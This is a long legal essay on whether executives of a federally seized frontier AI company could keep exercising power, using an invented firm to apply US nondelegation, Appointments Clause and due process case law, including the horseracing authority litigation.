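# Could a seized AI company's executives keep running it? Private managers and federal power in United States constitutional law

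## What would it mean for a seized company's executives to hold federal power?

The United States Constitution gives federal power to public institutions and to officials whom those institutions choose. Private people also do a good deal of the federal government's work, but constitutional law limits how much of its power the government may let them use. A government takeover of a frontier AI company, one of the handful of firms that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, would be an unusual case under that law. Few people know how to run such a company, and many of them already work there, so a government that wanted it to keep functioning would have good reason to retain its incumbent executives, the managers and directors whom its owners or board chose before the takeover. No president or department head would have picked these executives, and many of them would own stock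 in the company.

Keeping a seized company's executives in their jobs need not raise a constitutional problem. Whether it does depends on what they would do and who could overrule them. Choosing which researcher to promote is ordinary management, whoever owns the company, but only a government can fine a competitor that never agreed to pay.

### Forms of takeover

A takeover is any arrangement that gives the federal government the legal power to direct a company. The form of the takeover determines where the executives' authority comes from afterwards.

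In a physical seizure, officials take possession of the company's premises and run the business in the government's name. In 1952, President Harry Truman ordered such a seizure of the country's steel mills over their owners' objections, and the Supreme Court held it unlawful.

Conservatorship gives a public agency control of a company through legal status rather than possession. The agency takes over the powers of the company's shareholders, directors and officers, while the company continues to exist. The best-known examples are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage-finance companies that the federal government took over in 2008. Managers who stay on have only the authority that the agency gives back to them.

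Ordinary company law still applies when the government takes majority ownership. The government uses its voting shares to elect the board, which then keeps or replaces the executives. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* gives the example of Continental Illinois, then one of the largest American banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took a majority stake in it in 1984 as part of a bailout. Smaller holdings do not amount to a takeover, though some give the government influence over the company. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a share with special rights, reportedly gives it a permanent say over a few decisions, such as relocating jobs or cutting planned investment.

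The main obstacle to a president acquiring a majority stake in an AI company without going to Congress is the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, under which an agency may acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only where a federal law specifically authorises it. Justice Department memos from the 1990s seem to have treated the Act as a possible bar to controlling stakes, according to Lawfare, but the one court decision on its scope was more lenient. The government could argue that an AI company would not be acting "as an agency". It could also point to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, part of which lets the President make purchases "without regard" to other legal limits. Because the question is unsettled, a statute authorising the acquisition would be much safer.

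The mildest arrangement, direction by order or contract, stops short of a takeover. The company stays private and its owners still choose its managers, while the government gets something specific from it, such as a supply of goods, early access to a model, or a promise to keep a factory in the country. The executives may be under heavy pressure, but they still run a private business, and they hold no federal power unless the order or contract also puts them in charge of someone else.

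### An invented company and its four powers

Larkfield is an invented developer of frontier AI models. Suppose that Congress passes a statute taking it over and gives a federal department, say Commerce, the legal power to direct it. The statute leaves Larkfield's chief executive, its chief scientist and its board where they are. It might then let them hold any of four powers:

1. Operating the laboratory. They hire and pay researchers, decide which models to train, and guard the company's secrets.
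2. Releasing models. They decide when a finished model goes out, to whom, and with what safeguards.
3. Allocating scarce computing capacity to outside firms. The statute requires Larkfield to share its data centres. Hospitals, start-ups and competing developers apply for time on the machines, and the executives choose among them.
4. Inspecting and penalising rivals. They send staff into other developers' offices, demand records, and impose fines for unsafe practices.

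The executives exercised the first power before the takeover. They would be doing a regulator's work if they exercised the fourth. The second and third are harder to classify. A private company makes a business decision when it withholds a model, or rents computing time to one customer and turns away another. When its executives make that decision under a federal statute, the customer they turn away may have a complaint against the government.

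A real statute would also have to specify whether the department must approve a decision before it takes effect or can only reverse it later, who can dismiss the chief executive, and whether she and the other executives keep their shares. The legal answer depends on these details.

### The constitutional provisions at stake

Three parts of the Constitution bear on Larkfield. The vesting clauses, which open Articles I and II, give the federal government's legislative power to Congress and its executive power to the President. The private nondelegation doctrine rests on this separation of powers and bars government from giving federal power to private persons unless a public body supervises them. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court allows private actors to help a federal agency if they work as its subordinates and it has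 authority over their activities. A chief executive is therefore much more likely to be allowed to recommend a fine for the department to impose than to impose one herself.

The Appointments Clause, in Article II, governs how people are appointed to federal office. An officer of the United States holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant federal authority. The President must nominate officers and the Senate must consent, except that Congress may let the President alone, a court or a department head appoint inferior officers, who work under a superior. The Congressional Research Service explains that the clause is meant to make those who carry out the law answer to elected officials. Larkfield's board chose its chief executive, and the clause does not allow a company board to appoint officers. If her post is a federal office, her appointment is invalid even if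 she is good at the job.

The Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Supreme Court has relied on it to strike down a law that let some businesses set rules for their competitors. The clause would matter most to Larkfield's rivals. A small developer facing a fine could object that the people imposing it stand to profit if the developer fails. That objection would keep much of its force even if the President had appointed them all.

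A takeover could weaken the first of these objections while strengthening the one based on the Appointments Clause. The private nondelegation doctrine, which rests on the vesting clauses, covers private bodies, and a takeover might turn Larkfield into a government entity, a body that counts as part of the government for constitutional purposes whatever its statute calls it. The first objection would then largely fall away, and Congress would face a looser rule about how much guidance it must give to public bodies. But Larkfield's executives would then be running part of the government, which would make them look much more like officers.

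### State control of AI companies in 2025 and 2026

The federal government began taking stakes in prominent companies in 2025. It acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel that August, and its deal with the mining company MP Materials was to give it 15 percent of that company. By June 2026 it had acquired stakes in more than 20 companies, according to Huddleston and DeHaven's *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (2026), an article from the libertarian Cato Institute. Holdings the size of the Intel stake leave control with private shareholders, so the executives still answer to a private board.

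A dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Department of War, as the administration has called the Department of Defense since September 2025, raised the possibility that the government would compel an AI company to provide its services. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept a contract term permitting "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or the department might instead invoke the Defense Production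 Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

The alternative threat is the relevant one for Larkfield, because an order of that kind would have left Anthropic's executives in their jobs while the government overrode their terms of use. Hegseth instead chose to exclude Anthropic from government business. The lawsuits that followed concern that exclusion, so we can learn little from them about who may run a company under federal direction.

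Those lawsuits have so far produced opposite results under two different statutes. On 27 August the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process, and misapplied a procurement law. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the difference to the wording of the statutes, since the one in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and the one in the D.C. Circuit case covers risks from "any person". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions was not the kind of risk Congress had in mind, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds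 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The California ruling stayed in effect. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026).

In mid-2026 the government also temporarily restricted access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5, because officials believed that users could get around its safeguards. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in the Cairo Review, found that after this episode it was unclear who has the authority to release, delay or restrict a frontier model. This authority is Larkfield's second power, and it is already in dispute while the companies are still private.

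Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed the most detailed plan for public ownership. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) as S. 4825. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in newly issued stock, on companies whose AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year. The tax would give the government 50 percent of each company's equity, so a firm with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million. A new commission inside the Treasury would vote the stock and elect as many directors as the holding allowed. Those directors would have to advance goals such as worker welfare and public safety, even at the expense of the other shareholders.

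Whether this would be a takeover is debatable, because under ordinary voting rules the holder of exactly half the votes can block a resolution but cannot pass one alone. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, the bill's sponsor, similarly speaks of blocking harmful decisions and pushing for better policies. Under the text before the U.S. Senate, the government's votes would be cast by seven commissioners, whom the President would appoint with the Senate's consent. None could own a financial interest in a company subject to the tax or have worked for one in the two years before appointment, which would exclude the companies' current executives.

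The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Huddleston and DeHaven, drawing on their colleague Ilya Somin, add that forcing companies to surrender half their stock would probably be an unconstitutional taking of private property without just compensation. That objection concerns the owners' compensation and would not help a court decide what the managers may do once the government is in charge.

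In early June 2026, Trump floated a looser arrangement, a "partnership" in which the public would receive pieces of AI companies, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed handing over 5 percent of its equity, as Kalash notes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026). The American Action Forum, which argues against federal stakes in its paper *AI*, contends that even a gift of stock would need legislation, because Congress would have to create a fund and name an agency to hold the shares. A 5 percent holding would not give the government power to direct the company.

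None of these measures is a takeover. When Ackerman published *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) on 30 October, the government had not yet taken the step he urged. The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026 that the United States was not close to formal nationalisation. It expected the government to escalate gradually, first imposing reporting duties, then setting conditions on training and release, then directing how companies allocate their capacity. Seizure would be a serious option only if those steps failed or a crisis came. If that forecast is right, executives of private companies could be rationing computing time on federal instructions, much as in Larkfield's third power, well before Congress took over any company.

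## When may the government give public power to private people?

Most of the law on private people exercising federal power dates from the 1930s, when Congress tried to rescue failing industries by letting them write some of their own rules. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, trade associations drafted "codes of fair competition" for their industries, and a code became law once the President approved it. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in *Schechter Corp. v. United States* (1935), a case about New York's poultry trade.

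In *Schechter*, the Court remarked that giving lawmaking power to trade associations would be "utterly inconsistent" with Congress's constitutional duties. But the associations only proposed codes, and the statute failed because Congress had given the President almost no guidance on which ones to approve. This violated the public nondelegation doctrine, which requires Congress to give an agency or the President an "intelligible principle" to follow when granting them discretion. The rule is easy to satisfy, since the Court has almost always found such a principle in the statutes it has examined, but an official's approval cannot make up for a statute with no standards at all. If Congress let Larkfield's executives draft safety rules for the whole AI industry and told the Commerce Department to approve whichever ones it liked, competitors could object to the department's power as well as the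 executives'.

### Wages and hours in the coal mines

The Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935 went further, because it let private parties make binding rules that no official had to approve. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half of its miners, those hours applied to every company in the industry's code. Within each coal district, producers of more than two-thirds of the coal could similarly agree on minimum wages with representatives of most of the miners. Once they filed the agreement with a federal labour board, every other code member in the district had to pay those wages. Producers' votes counted by tonnage, so a few large companies could outvote many small ones.

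Joining the code was voluntary only in name. Every producer owed a tax of 15 percent on the sale price of its coal, but producers that accepted and obeyed the code got back 90 percent of the tax. On $100,000 of coal, a company that complied would pay $1,500 instead of $15,000. The federal government also refused to buy coal from mines that did not comply and made its contractors promise not to use that coal on government work.

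The directors of the Carter Coal Company thought the statute unconstitutional and bad for business. They voted to join the code anyway because they feared the tax might bankrupt the company. A stockholder sued to stop them, and the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936).

The main opinion gives two reasons against the wage and hours provisions in a single paragraph. First, the Court wrote that producing coal is a private activity whereas regulating its production is necessarily a governmental function, and Congress had given that function to people who held no public office. Second, the law presumes that officials are disinterested, but these producers would be setting labour costs for their competitors. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" and concluded, in the same paragraph, that it violated the Due Process Clause.

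Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes distinguished the two reasons in a separate opinion. The government had argued that Congress may write a law that takes effect when some event occurs, and that here the event was an agreement between producers and miners. Hughes answered that this reasoning would remove every limit on delegation, since a statute could treat any private person's orders as an "event" and so make them law. He also thought it denied due process to let one group of businesses and workers make rules for others who had not agreed to them. No justice defended the wage and hours provisions. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, in dissent, thought it too early to rule on them and said his silence did not mean he approved.

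The decision is a weaker precedent than its language suggests. The Court had already held that Congress could not regulate miners' wages and hours at all, because mining was a local activity and not interstate commerce. It abandoned that view of the commerce power within a few years. The discussion of delegation takes up less than two pages of a forty-page opinion, and gave the Court an additional reason to strike down provisions it had already found invalid. Later courts have still treated it as good law. If they apply it to Larkfield, the executives' power to fine rivals would be more vulnerable than the coal scheme was, because the executives could act without anyone else's agreement, whereas the large coal producers needed the agreement of most of the miners.

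### Growers who voted and boards that proposed

Three years later, in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that gave private people a veto. Under the Tobacco Inspection Act of 1935, the Secretary of Agriculture set standards for tobacco and chose the auction markets where federal inspectors had to certify it before sale. He could choose a market only if two-thirds of the growers voting in a referendum agreed. Growers who voted against inspection still had to accept it if the referendum passed.

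Hughes also wrote the opinion in *Currin*, and he distinguished the coal case. The coal producers and miners had determined the content of the rule by setting the wages and hours. The tobacco growers only decided whether a federal rule would apply at their market, and Congress had made their consent a condition of its own law. A statute on Larkfield's model could use the same device by allowing the government to inspect AI laboratories only if two-thirds of developers voted for it. Larkfield could vote like any other developer, provided that officials wrote the inspection rules.

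Congress had meanwhile replaced the coal statute with one that focused on prices. About twenty district boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices to the federal National Bituminous Coal Commission, which could approve, disapprove or modify them. The pressure to join the industry code was at least as strong as before, because producers outside it owed a 19½ percent tax on their sales and members were exempt. An Arkansas mining company that had refused to join sued to block the tax, and in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) the Supreme Court ruled against the company.

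The Court briefly rejected the argument that Congress had delegated its legislative authority to the industry. It wrote that the code members "function subordinately to the Commission" because the Commission set the prices and supervised the boards. The requirement that a private body be subordinate to a federal agency comes from this passage. The statute also avoided the defect in *Schechter* because it gave the Commission detailed standards for setting prices, including the average cost of production in each area.

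The boards in *Adkins* consisted of producers with an interest in the prices they proposed, and the Court did not discuss whether that interest mattered once a public body made the final decision. *Adkins* is therefore good precedent for letting Larkfield's chief executive propose a fine for the Commerce Department to impose, but it gives weak support to the claim that her shareholding is irrelevant.

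### The Universal Service Fund

The Supreme Court explained much more fully what makes a private body subordinate in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires telecommunications carriers to pay for the fund, and their bill came to $8.4 billion in 2024. Each quarter the FCC sets a percentage, called the contribution factor, by dividing the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' projected revenue. If the factor is 25 percent, a carrier that expects $100 million in revenue owes $25 million, which it may pass on to its customers.

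Since 1998 the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), a private non-profit corporation owned by an association of carriers, has managed the fund day to day. USAC bills the carriers, collects their money and pays out the subsidies under FCC rules. It also supplies the revenue and expense projections used to calculate the contribution factor. To project revenue, it adds up the carriers' own estimates. Projecting expenses takes more work, although the FCC's rules determine who qualifies for a subsidy and provide formulas for calculating it.

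USAC submits its expense projections at least 60 days before the quarter begins and its revenue figures at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews them, changes them if it wants to, and publishes the factor. It then has 14 days to make revisions, after which its regulations treat the factor as approved.

Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, challenged the FCC's proposed factor of 25.2 percent for the first quarter of 2022. It argued that Congress had given the FCC the power to tax without any real limit, and that the FCC had let a private company decide how much tax to collect. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three.

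Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, first considered the general relationship between the FCC and USAC. The FCC appoints USAC's directors and approves its budget. USAC may not make policy, must follow the FCC's instructions, and must ask for guidance where the rules are unclear. Anyone who objects to a USAC action can have the FCC consider the matter afresh. Kagan treated the contribution factor as the critical point, and found that USAC's role was advisory there too. Its projections had no legal effect until the FCC had reviewed them and used them to set the factor.

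Consumers' Research argued that USAC's figures could take effect if the FCC did nothing, because the regulations "deemed" the factor approved after 14 days. Kagan replied that the FCC had already vetted the projections, calculated the factor and announced it before the 14 days began. The waiting period only gave the FCC a further chance to change its mind.

The challengers also argued that the FCC's review was a rubber stamp because the agency almost never changed USAC's numbers. The Court held that the frequency of revisions did not matter. It was enough that a private recommendation could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Kagan added that a low rejection rate is hard to interpret. The FCC might be paying no attention, but USAC might just as well have discussed its figures with the agency before submitting them, or the job might be so narrow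 that they seldom disagreed.

This holding would help a government that wanted to rely on Larkfield's executives. Commerce officials would probably know less about frontier models than the executives did, and would probably accept most of their recommendations. A rival could not win a private nondelegation case by showing how often the officials accepted them.

Larkfield differs from USAC in two ways, however. First, its owners, not the department, would have chosen its board. That may not make the arrangement unconstitutional, because the Court in *Adkins* upheld boards of coal producers without relying on who had selected them. The second difference, in the work itself, is more troubling. USAC adds up figures and applies detailed rules, whereas deciding whether a new model is safe to release takes judgement that no regulation could fully replace. Kagan's reasoning does not expressly depend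 on how much judgement the private adviser uses, but she did stress that USAC made no policy.

A statute would also be risky if it let Larkfield's proposals take effect unless an official objected in time. The FCC's silence was harmless because the agency had already made a decision. If the Commerce Department had reviewed nothing before the objection period began, a rival could fairly argue that no public official had decided anything.

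The Supreme Court also rejected a theory that would have made mixed arrangements much harder to defend. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, had held that Congress's delegation to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on USAC were unlawful in combination, without deciding whether either was unlawful by itself. It cited *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that gave an official two layers of protection from dismissal by the President. Kagan answered that both layers restricted the same power, the President's power to remove officials, so each made the other worse. The two delegation rules address different problems, since the public one bars Congress from letting an agency legislate and the private one bars the government from letting people outside it govern. A statute would therefore not be invalid merely because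 it both gave Commerce broad but adequate guidance and let Larkfield's executives advise it.

All of these cases dealt with rules, prices or charges for an entire industry. They left open how the test applies to a private body that investigates and punishes particular companies. The appeals courts have disagreed on that question in the horseracing litigation.

### Separation of powers or due process?

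The Court has never settled which part of the Constitution the private nondelegation doctrine comes from. The usual answer is the vesting clauses. In his separate opinion in *Consumers' Research*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained that agencies may make rules because an official who fills in the details of a statute, guided by an intelligible principle, is executing the law rather than making it. The official can do so because the Constitution gives executive power to the President, who acts through subordinates. A private company, by contrast, has no share in legislative or executive power, however clear Congress's guidance. Justice Samuel Alito argued along these lines in a 2015 case about Amtrak, the national passenger railway. On this account, a private body's self-interest is irrelevant, so Congress could not give unsupervised federal power even to a charity with no stake in the industry.

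Alexander Volokh, a law professor at Emory University, denies that a separate doctrine governs grants of public power to private people. He argued this to the Supreme Court in a brief for the Reason Foundation and the Goldwater Institute, written before the Court decided *Consumers' Research* and reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *My Amicus Cert Petition in the Horseracing Case*. He reads *Carter Coal* as a due process case about businesses with power over their competitors. He treats the remark about trade associations in *Schechter* as an aside, because the statute in that case gave the power to the President.

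Volokh also cites at least four cases, including *Currin*, in which the Court upheld delegations to private parties. In 1908, for example, it upheld a statute that let the American Railway Association set a standard for railway equipment. The justices relied on an earlier decision about the Treasury Secretary's authority to inspect imported tea, calling that decision "completely in point". Volokh argues that because the Court used a precedent about a cabinet secretary to settle a case about a trade association, it cannot have been applying a stricter rule to private bodies.

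In his view, the nondelegation doctrine concerns how much power Congress gives away, and other parts of the Constitution govern who may receive it. He thinks the people who run the horseracing authority hold their posts in violation of the Appointments Clause. But he worries that a ban on all unsupervised private use of government power would prohibit too much, including private prisons and the lawsuits that private citizens may bring on the government's behalf. The Appointments Clause covers only people with significant authority, so it would not restrict minor tasks.

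Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson shares some of his doubts. She joined the majority in *Consumers' Research* but wrote separately, citing an article by Volokh, that she was sceptical of the private nondelegation doctrine as "a viable and independent doctrine". She found nothing in the Constitution's text that flatly bars delegations to private parties. She did not ask the Court to resolve the issue, because nobody in the case had raised it and the challenge failed anyway.

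The replies to Volokh rest mainly on the language of the cases. *Carter Coal* describes its problem as "legislative delegation", and Hughes treated delegation in that case as an objection separate from due process. The Fifth Circuit has read *Carter Coal* and *Schechter* together as forbidding Congress from giving governmental power to private bodies that no agency controls. *Currin* is also weaker support than Volokh suggests, because the growers in that case did not write the rule that bound their neighbours.

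He told the Court that it had repeatedly declined to classify *Carter Coal* as a nondelegation case. That argument is weaker now, because in 2025 the majority called *Carter Coal* "the leading case" on private nondelegation and said that government violates the doctrine when it "allows non-governmental entities to govern".

That language binds lower courts for now, but it does not fully answer Volokh. The majority assumed that the doctrine existed and found no violation, so it did not need to explain where the doctrine came from. In describing *Carter Coal*, it also quoted the passage that best fits his reading, about private persons with interests adverse to those of others in their industry.

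The choice between the two accounts could decide a case about Larkfield. Suppose the executives sold their shares and the company stopped competing with other developers. If *Carter Coal* is about self-interest, most of the due process objection to letting the executives fine those developers would disappear. If it is about the vesting clauses, the department would still have to control each fine, because the executives would still be private persons. If the executives instead kept their shares, sending every proposed fine to the department for approval might satisfy the vesting clauses but would not resolve a rival's due process objection.

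### Permission from Congress

An arrangement that the Constitution allows may still be unlawful if Congress never authorised it. Agencies have only the powers that statutes give them, so an agency needs statutory permission to let outsiders exercise any of its authority.

In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit said that a federal agency may not delegate its power to outsiders, whether private companies or state governments, without affirmative evidence that Congress wanted to allow it. The FCC had to decide where established telephone companies must lease parts of their networks to competitors, and the court held that it could not pass many of those decisions to state utility commissions. When Congress gives a power to the head of an agency, courts presume that he may delegate it to his own staff, because he remains responsible for what they do. Delegating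 to outsiders makes it harder for voters to tell whom to blame for a decision, and the outsiders might pursue goals that differ from the agency's.

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, agencies may still ask outsiders to gather facts or offer advice, and may sometimes make an outsider's consent a reasonable condition of their own approval. But the court warned that an agency may not rubber-stamp other people's decisions and call them advice. That warning is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's later statement that an agency's approval counts no matter how freely the agency gives it. Both rulings can stand because the earlier one interpreted a statute and the later one interpreted the Constitution, but a future court might decide that the reasoning of *Consumers' Research* applies to both kinds of question.

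That case raised the same issue, because the FCC had given USAC its role by regulation. The Fifth Circuit called the arrangement an "unauthorized subdelegation". The Supreme Court found no transfer of power, because the FCC had made every decision itself and taken only non-binding advice from USAC.

The form of a takeover therefore affects what the company's existing executives may do for an agency. If Congress passed a statute that expressly let Larkfield's executives inspect other laboratories, the only remaining questions would be constitutional. If the statute gave the inspection power to the Commerce Department and did not mention the company, the department could ask the executives for technical advice but probably could not let them decide whom to fine. If the government bought a majority of Larkfield's shares under an existing law, neither the purchase nor the board's vote to keep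 the chief executive would give her authority over another company.

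## How much supervision is enough?

Most of the recent law on private bodies that investigate and punish people comes from thoroughbred racing. Before 2020 the states regulated the sport through 38 separate systems. Congress then passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 (the Act), which introduced national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. A private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (the Authority), runs the programme. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair business practices, oversees it.

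The Authority's board has nine members, five from outside the racing industry and four from inside it, and the FTC appoints none of them. Industry fees fund the Authority. Owners, trainers, jockeys and others in the sport must register with it to take part in the races it covers, and must agree to obey its rules and cooperate with its investigators. The Authority drafts those rules and investigates suspected violations. It can issue subpoenas (binding demands for evidence), impose fines and suspensions, and ask a federal court for an injunction, an order to stop breaking the rules. In doping cases, the Act requires it to have another private organisation investigate and bring charges on its behalf. Anyone the Authority punishes can appeal to an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside an agency, and can then ask the FTC's commissioners to take the case.

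If Congress copied the Act for artificial intelligence, giving Larkfield the Authority's role and the Commerce Department the FTC's, Larkfield's executives could inspect and penalise rivals, the fourth of their possible powers.

### Rules the agency can rewrite

Under the original Act, the FTC had to approve any rule that was "consistent" with the Act and with rules it had already approved. It could not reject a rule merely because it disagreed with the policy. When members of the public objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's views. Horsemen's associations sued in Texas, and in 2022 the Fifth Circuit struck the Act down because a private corporation was making federal policy that the FTC could not correct.

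Congress amended the Act before the year ended. The FTC may now "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules when it finds this necessary or appropriate to ensure fair administration or further the Act's purposes. On 3 January 2023 the FTC announced that it could now make its own policy choices.

Three federal appeals courts, the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits, have since accepted the amended rulemaking system. In the Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025), Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton explained that the Authority's drafts bind nobody until the FTC approves them, and that the FTC can rewrite them afterwards because it disagrees with the policy. The FTC therefore has the final say on the rules, and the public knows whom to blame for a bad one. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan reached the same conclusion for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective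 Association v. Black* (2026). He wrote that the original problem was the agency's inability to overrule the private body's rules, not the fact that a private body proposed them.

The challengers' best remaining argument was about timing. The FTC must still approve or reject a proposal within 60 days of publishing it, and must approve it if it is consistent with the Act and the existing rules. Changing a rule usually requires public notice and comment, which can take much longer. A rule the FTC disliked could therefore bind the industry for months.

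Both courts answered that the FTC could close this gap in advance. It could delay the start date of every new rule to give itself time for revisions. The Sixth Circuit noted that it could also delay publishing a proposal until its own version was ready, because the 60 days run only from publication. Once the FTC has adopted its own rule, any proposal that conflicts with it fails the consistency test. It was enough that the FTC could take these steps, because the challengers had brought a facial challenge, a claim that a statute is invalid in all its applications. Someone subject to an unwanted rule could still sue over that particular rule.

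Texas also objected that the FTC neither appoints the Authority's board nor approves its budget, whereas the FCC did both for the private administrator in *Consumers' Research*, the 2025 telephone-subsidy case. Duncan agreed that the cases differed in this way but thought that the final say over the rules mattered far more. On that reasoning, Larkfield's executives could draft safety rules for the whole AI industry even though the company's owners had chosen its board, as long as Commerce could reject or rewrite each draft before it took effect.

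### Two courts, two rounds

The Fifth Circuit did not consider the Authority's enforcement powers in 2022. The Sixth Circuit ruled on them first, in 2023, and upheld both the powers and the amended rulemaking. Oklahoma, which led that challenge, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the Court refused on 24 June 2024.

Eleven days later the Fifth Circuit disagreed with the Sixth Circuit. It accepted the rulemaking system but held that the enforcement provisions gave federal power to a private body without enough supervision. Oklahoma asked the justices to reconsider their refusal. In September the Eighth Circuit's *Bill Walmsley v. FTC* (2024) sided with the Sixth Circuit, over a partial dissent. The Supreme Court put the Fifth Circuit's ruling on hold in October and agreed to hear *Consumers' Research* the following month.

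On 30 June 2025, the Court vacated all three horseracing judgments and told the appeals courts to reconsider them in light of that case. The Sixth Circuit upheld the enforcement provisions again on 17 December 2025, and the Fifth Circuit struck them down again on 11 June 2026. The Eighth Circuit had not issued a new decision by that date.

Both courts test whether the private body is subordinate to the agency, but they disagree on whether the agency must approve the body's actions in advance or can review them afterwards.

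### Searches before anyone at the FTC has agreed

Duncan started with what the Authority may do before the FTC becomes involved. The Authority, or the private organisation acting for it, decides whom to investigate, whose records to demand, which premises to search, whom to charge and what penalty to impose. The Act does not require it to ask the FTC first and, in his reading, does not let the FTC call off an investigation. He reasoned that these powers are all executive functions, so a private body that performs them without the agency's permission is not the agency's subordinate.

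By 3 June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. Duncan described two cases to show what can happen before an appeal. In the first, three private investigators went to the home of a woman named Lynch to serve her with notice of an alleged doping violation. According to her filing with the FTC, they pressured her while questioning her in a small room, and they searched her barn and her mother's car for banned substances. The Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for four years. She appealed but then settled.

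In the other case, investigators searched the trailer of a veterinarian named Perez and found two buckets of a substance whose ban had taken effect two weeks earlier. The Authority accepted that he had bought it long before the ban, had forgotten about it and had not tried to use it on a horse. It still fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

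The Perez case is better evidence of inadequate supervision over searches than over fines. The FTC could have reversed the penalty and chose not to, and under *Consumers' Research* a private body remains subordinate even if the agency is reluctant to overrule it. But no appeal could have undone the search of the trailer.

The Sixth Circuit emphasized that no sanction becomes final until the FTC has had a chance to review the case afresh. The Supreme Court had relied partly on that kind of review when it found the telephone-subsidy administrator subordinate to the FCC. The Sixth Circuit also pointed out that private people have often helped enforce American law. Privately employed patrolmen have served as special police, and at times private lawyers regularly conducted criminal prosecutions. The court considered agency supervision decisive, even for work that looks like law enforcement.

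Duncan thought *Consumers' Research* helped his side because the administrator's projections had no legal or practical effect until the FCC acted on them, whereas a search affects its target as soon as investigators arrive. He seems right about searches. The Supreme Court treated the projections' lack of effect as critical, and later review cannot restore someone's privacy. The Sixth Circuit's comparison fits much better for a fine that nobody has paid yet.

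Duncan imagined a city that lets a private group of car enthusiasts point radar guns at traffic, pull over speeding drivers and give them tickets. The police department and ultimately the mayor review the fines. Anyone would say that the enthusiasts enforce the speed limit, he wrote, because people already regard a police stop as enforcement whatever happens to the ticket. The example is persuasive, but largely because the enthusiasts stop the drivers themselves. If they only photographed speeding cars and sent the pictures to the police, who then decided whether to issue a ticket, most people would say that the police were enforcing the law. Some of the Authority's work resembles making the stops, and some resembles taking the photographs.

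### Penalties, settlements and lawsuits

The Authority's fines and bans apply as soon as it decides a case, even during an appeal, unless the administrative law judge or the FTC puts them on hold. A jockey suspended for 30 days could serve the whole suspension before anyone at the FTC looked at the evidence. Duncan saw this as another reason to think that review came too late. The Sixth Circuit considered the power to suspend a penalty sufficient, at least for a facial challenge, because the FTC can use it whenever the Authority tries to punish someone too soon.

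Settlements are a harder problem for the Act's defenders. Someone facing a long and expensive appeal may accept a smaller fine instead, as many defendants do. If only the FTC's review turns the Authority's work into lawful enforcement, Duncan asked, who enforced the law against a person who settled? That person has paid without a decision by any public official. The Sixth Circuit relied on the opportunity for review, so it would probably answer that a person who gives up that opportunity cannot complain about losing it. That answer is less convincing when the penalty already applies and the defendant needs to get back to work.

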